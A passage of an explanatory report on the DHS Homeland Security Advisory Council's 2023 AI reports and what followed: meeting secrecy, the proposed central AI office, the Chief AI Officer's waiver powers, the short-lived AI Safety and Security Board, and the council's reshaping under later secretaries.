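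The council was to meet online from 4 to 5 p.m. on 29 August. The date was a Tuesday, though DHS called it a Thursday. In that hour the subcommittee's leaders were to brief the council, the members were to debate and vote on the report, and senior DHS officials were to speak. Unless the members had read the draft beforehand, they would have had little time to examine it.

The draft carried two markings, For Official Use Only and Law Enforcement Sensitive, which restrict the release of unclassified government documents. Neither marking is in itself a legal ground for closing an advisory meeting. The Secretary has to rely on one of the exemptions in the Government in the Sunshine Act, and DHS cited two:

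- Exemption 7 protects investigatory records compiled for law enforcement, but only if their release would cause one of several listed harms, such as revealing investigative techniques or endangering officers.
- Exemption 9(B) protects information whose premature release would be likely to "significantly frustrate" an action that an agency proposes to take.

DHS explained its decision almost entirely in terms of 9(B). It wrote that disclosure could frustrate "proposed agency actions", but did not identify the actions or explain how the law enforcement exemption applied. This left the public no way to check whether the secrecy was justified. It may well have been, since a report on how smugglers could use AI to get past cargo inspections, for example, might have to describe how the inspections work. But DHS could have held a short open session on the less sensitive findings, as it had closed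 only part of the council's meeting in December 2022.

Members of the public could still send written comments until 25 August, on a draft they were not allowed to read.

The notice shows that DHS planned a closed meeting of the council on 29 August to vote on the defence report, but it does not confirm that the council met or approved the report. The council's next agenda omitted the report, but DHS signed that agenda on 24 August, before the closed meeting was due, so the omission is not evidence either way. The meeting probably went ahead, since the draft was ready and DHS had set a date, but the result of the vote remains unconfirmed. The notice included none of the report's findings, so it is not possible to say what defences the subcommittee recommended or whether the department adopted them.

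### The open meeting of 14 September

The AI Mission Focused Subcommittee studied the department's own use of AI, and its report was on the council's agenda for Thursday 14 September. According to the Federal Register notice, the council was to meet in person at the department's St. Elizabeths campus in Washington from 2 to 4:30 p.m. to debate and vote on four draft reports. The agenda also included remarks from DHS leaders, the swearing-in of a new member and updates on earlier recommendations.

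The public could listen by teleconference and speak during a comment period, but had little chance to study the four draft reports. DHS planned to send them only to people who had registered to take part, and only after registration closed at 5 p.m. the day before. Written comments were due at the same time, so anyone who wanted to respond to the text had to do so orally, with less than a day to read it.

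The subcommittee proposed a central AI office for the department. According to Bennet's *DHS Advisory Council Approves Recommendations on AI Use, Workforce Development, Grant Program* (2023), the office could enforce policy and use the department's data systems and "lakes" to improve its operations. A data lake is a large store of data from many sources, often kept in its original form. Potomac Officers Club's *DHS Council Subcommittees Recommend Workforce, AI Process Improvements* (2023) describes the office's purpose as promoting the use of AI inside DHS.

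These purposes could conflict, because an office that wants agencies to adopt AI quickly may be reluctant to stop them. They could also be two parts of one job, much as they were in Hysen's post as Chief AI Officer. Neither outlet described the proposed office's budget, staff or powers over individual agencies. Both relied on an announcement DHS made the day after the meeting, so their agreement on the main points is not independent confirmation.

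The advice on data fits the department's structure. DHS consists of agencies with their own missions and computer systems, and an AI model that one agency builds can be of limited use if another agency holds the relevant records. But if the agencies combine their records, information that a traveller gives for one purpose could end up in a model built for another. The trade accounts mention the benefit to operations but no safeguards for shared data.

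The council also amended the report, which is the best evidence that its members did more than approve what the subcommittee gave them. Potomac Officers Club reported that the change was about "maintaining human involvement in AI decision-making".

How much the amendment required of DHS depends on what "involvement" means, which could be anything from an officer approving each decision to a manager checking results once a year. It would have changed little for the vehicle models and surveillance towers at the border, where officers already made the decisions. It could matter more in immigration. In his testimony of the same day, published by the House Oversight Committee, Hysen wrote that AI would give immigration officers "decision support" to move simpler applications along faster. An officer could be involved in hundreds of such cases by approving them on a model's advice, without really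 deciding any of them.

According to Bennet, the council approved the reports on AI, grants and the workforce. The fourth report on the agenda, on alternatives to detention, is missing from both trade accounts. The council may have postponed it, rejected it or approved it without DHS announcing the result. DHS had also planned separate subcommittees on workplaces and workforce skills. By September a single workforce report gave advice on both training and hybrid work, so DHS had apparently merged the two.

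Both AI reports were close to schedule. The closed meeting was set for just over five months after the March memo, and the open one took place about five and a half months after it. Both dates met the summer deadline by the calendar, since autumn began on 23 September. The defence report kept to the timetable in a more limited sense, because its planned vote was not public.

### What DHS did afterwards

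When DHS announced the September results, Mayorkas said that the council's "impact can be felt across DHS," including in the department's work on AI, as Bennet reported. He may have been referring to informal discussions or just thanking the members. The council had approved its AI advice only the day before, so he could hardly have meant that DHS had already carried it out.

At the same meeting, DHS officials cited the recent creation of a customer experience directorate as an example of the council's earlier advice put into practice, according to Potomac Officers Club. Accounts of the department's later steps on AI contain no comparable statement about either AI report.

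Mayorkas appointed Hysen as Chief AI Officer on the day of the vote, so DHS must have decided on the appointment before the council had formally given any advice. The proposal for a central office could still have had some influence if officials had seen the draft. Hysen did not mention the council in his written testimony, and referred only in general terms to work with "external experts".

The department's AI Roadmap of March 2024, which set out plans for using AI across DHS, is another place to look for the council's influence. IBM's *DHS establishes the Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board* summarizes the roadmap's three pilot projects. Homeland Security Investigations would test AI in investigations of fentanyl and child sexual exploitation. The Federal Emergency Management Agency would use it to help communities plan to reduce disaster damage, and U.S. Citizenship and Immigration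 Services would use it to train officers.

The department had planned much of this before the council's vote could have affected it. In September 2023 Hysen wrote that language models could find new leads in investigators' reports and generative AI could train employees with "realistic and changing scenarios". The fentanyl and child abuse work also matched assignments Mayorkas had given the task force in April 2023. The simplest explanation is that DHS developed the pilots from its own plans, although the subcommittee could have encouraged officials to go ahead with them.

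The inspector general's February 2025 audit listed 20 areas of AI governance that still needed work, Nextgov reported. The department evidently still had oversight problems despite having a Chief AI Officer.

By 2026 the Chief AI Officer had much more power. A revised directive on the department's use of AI took effect in September of that year. Wilkinson (2026), in *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*, reported that it allows the officer to waive any of its requirements, including the bans on certain uses, as long as the waiver is consistent with law, regulation and government-wide policy. Rachel Levinson-Waldman of the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, thought a capable officer could always find a justification for a waiver. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, objected that waivers have no expiry date and need no independent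 review by the privacy or civil rights offices.

The subcommittee had wanted a central office that could enforce policy, whereas DHS now has a central official who can also suspend it. The directive also requires DHS to share its AI models, code and related data across the department. This resembles the subcommittee's advice on data systems, but Wilkinson links it to an April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office and does not mention the council.

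### The AI Safety and Security Board

In April 2024 DHS created another panel of outside advisers on AI, separate from the council. DHS's *Establishment of the Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board* (2024) explains that DHS set up the board under President Biden's executive order on AI of 30 October 2023. The notice does not mention the council's reports, so there is no basis for treating the board as a result of them.

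The board's subject was the use of AI in critical infrastructure. Its members could advise on new risks, responses to threats and "guardrails" for infrastructure owners and operators. The board covered only infrastructure, so its task was narrower than the defence subcommittee's in that respect, but it could also have considered AI failures that no attack had caused, such as a malfunction in a grid operator's system.

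Mayorkas chaired the board himself, without a vote, whereas the council had outside co-chairs. The board could have up to 35 other members. He exempted it from FACA because of the "sensitive nature of the subject matter", so the board, unlike the council, could always meet in private.

The board's membership was publicly known and dominated by business. SecurityWeek reported that its 22 members included the chief executives of Adobe, IBM, Delta Air Lines, Northrop Grumman, the chipmaker AMD and Amazon's cloud division. The board also included civil rights advocates, the Stanford AI scientist Fei-Fei Li, and two elected officials, Maryland's governor Wes Moore and Seattle's mayor Bruce Harrell. Several of the companies sold AI or the computers needed to run it, so they brought expertise but also had a financial interest in how cautiously infrastructure operators would use the technology.

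The board lasted less than a year. Axios' *Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench* (2025) reports that DHS dismissed its members in January 2025. DHS's *Notice of Termination of Discretionary Federal Advisory Committees* (2025) abolished the board and seven other panels that March.

### The council after Mayorkas

The January dismissals also ended the council that had voted on the AI reports. On 20 January 2025, the day President Trump returned to office, acting secretary Benjamine Huffman terminated all memberships of DHS advisory committees, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS terminates all advisory committee members* (2025). He cited the misuse of resources and the need to focus on national security. Carrie Cordero, a national security lawyer who had joined the council in March 2022, left that day, according to a biography published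 by American University Washington College of Law.

Kristi Noem, the new Secretary, renewed the council's charter in March 2025, shortly before it was due to lapse. She reduced the maximum membership from 40 to 35, gave all members three-year terms and replaced the co-chairs with a chair and vice chair, as described in the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS Secretary makes structural changes to the Homeland Security Advisory Council (HSAC)* (2025).

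In June Trump and Noem named 22 members to the council. Governor Henry McMaster of South Carolina became chair, and the other members included former New York mayor Rudolph Giuliani and Noem's chief adviser, Corey Lewandowski. Andreessen had the clearest connection to the AI industry of any member. Edwards reported that DHS called the new body the "America First HSAC" and described its members as committed to the president's agenda.

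*Kristi Noem Looks to Fire Homeland Workers 'Who Don't Like Us'* (Gilmer, 2025), an account of the new council's first meeting on 2 July, does not mention AI. Noem asked for advice on firing employees who opposed the administration's work, on policies to keep the country secure in 20 years' time, and on legal powers that DHS had never used. The question about the next 20 years could include AI, and Mayorkas had referred to the same period when he talked about AI in April 2023, but Noem's request was much more general than his.

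DHS scheduled another meeting for 10 December 2025, at which Noem was to discuss "new taskings". DHS's *Notice of Partially Closed Federal Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025) lists a one-hour session that the public could watch online and a closed session of two and a half hours. The notice's summary does not give the subjects of the taskings, so it is unknown whether any concerned AI.

Noem's successor, Markwayne Mullin, added three members in September 2026, according to Newsroom America's *DHS Secretary Mullin Appoints Three New Members to Homeland Security Advisory Council* (2026). They were Mark Blair, a training commander in a Florida sheriff's office; Lindsey de la Torre, the head of a national security company; and Louis Gregory, an entertainment producer and former law enforcement official. DHS mentioned no AI experience when it announced the appointments, and it announced no new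 study with them.
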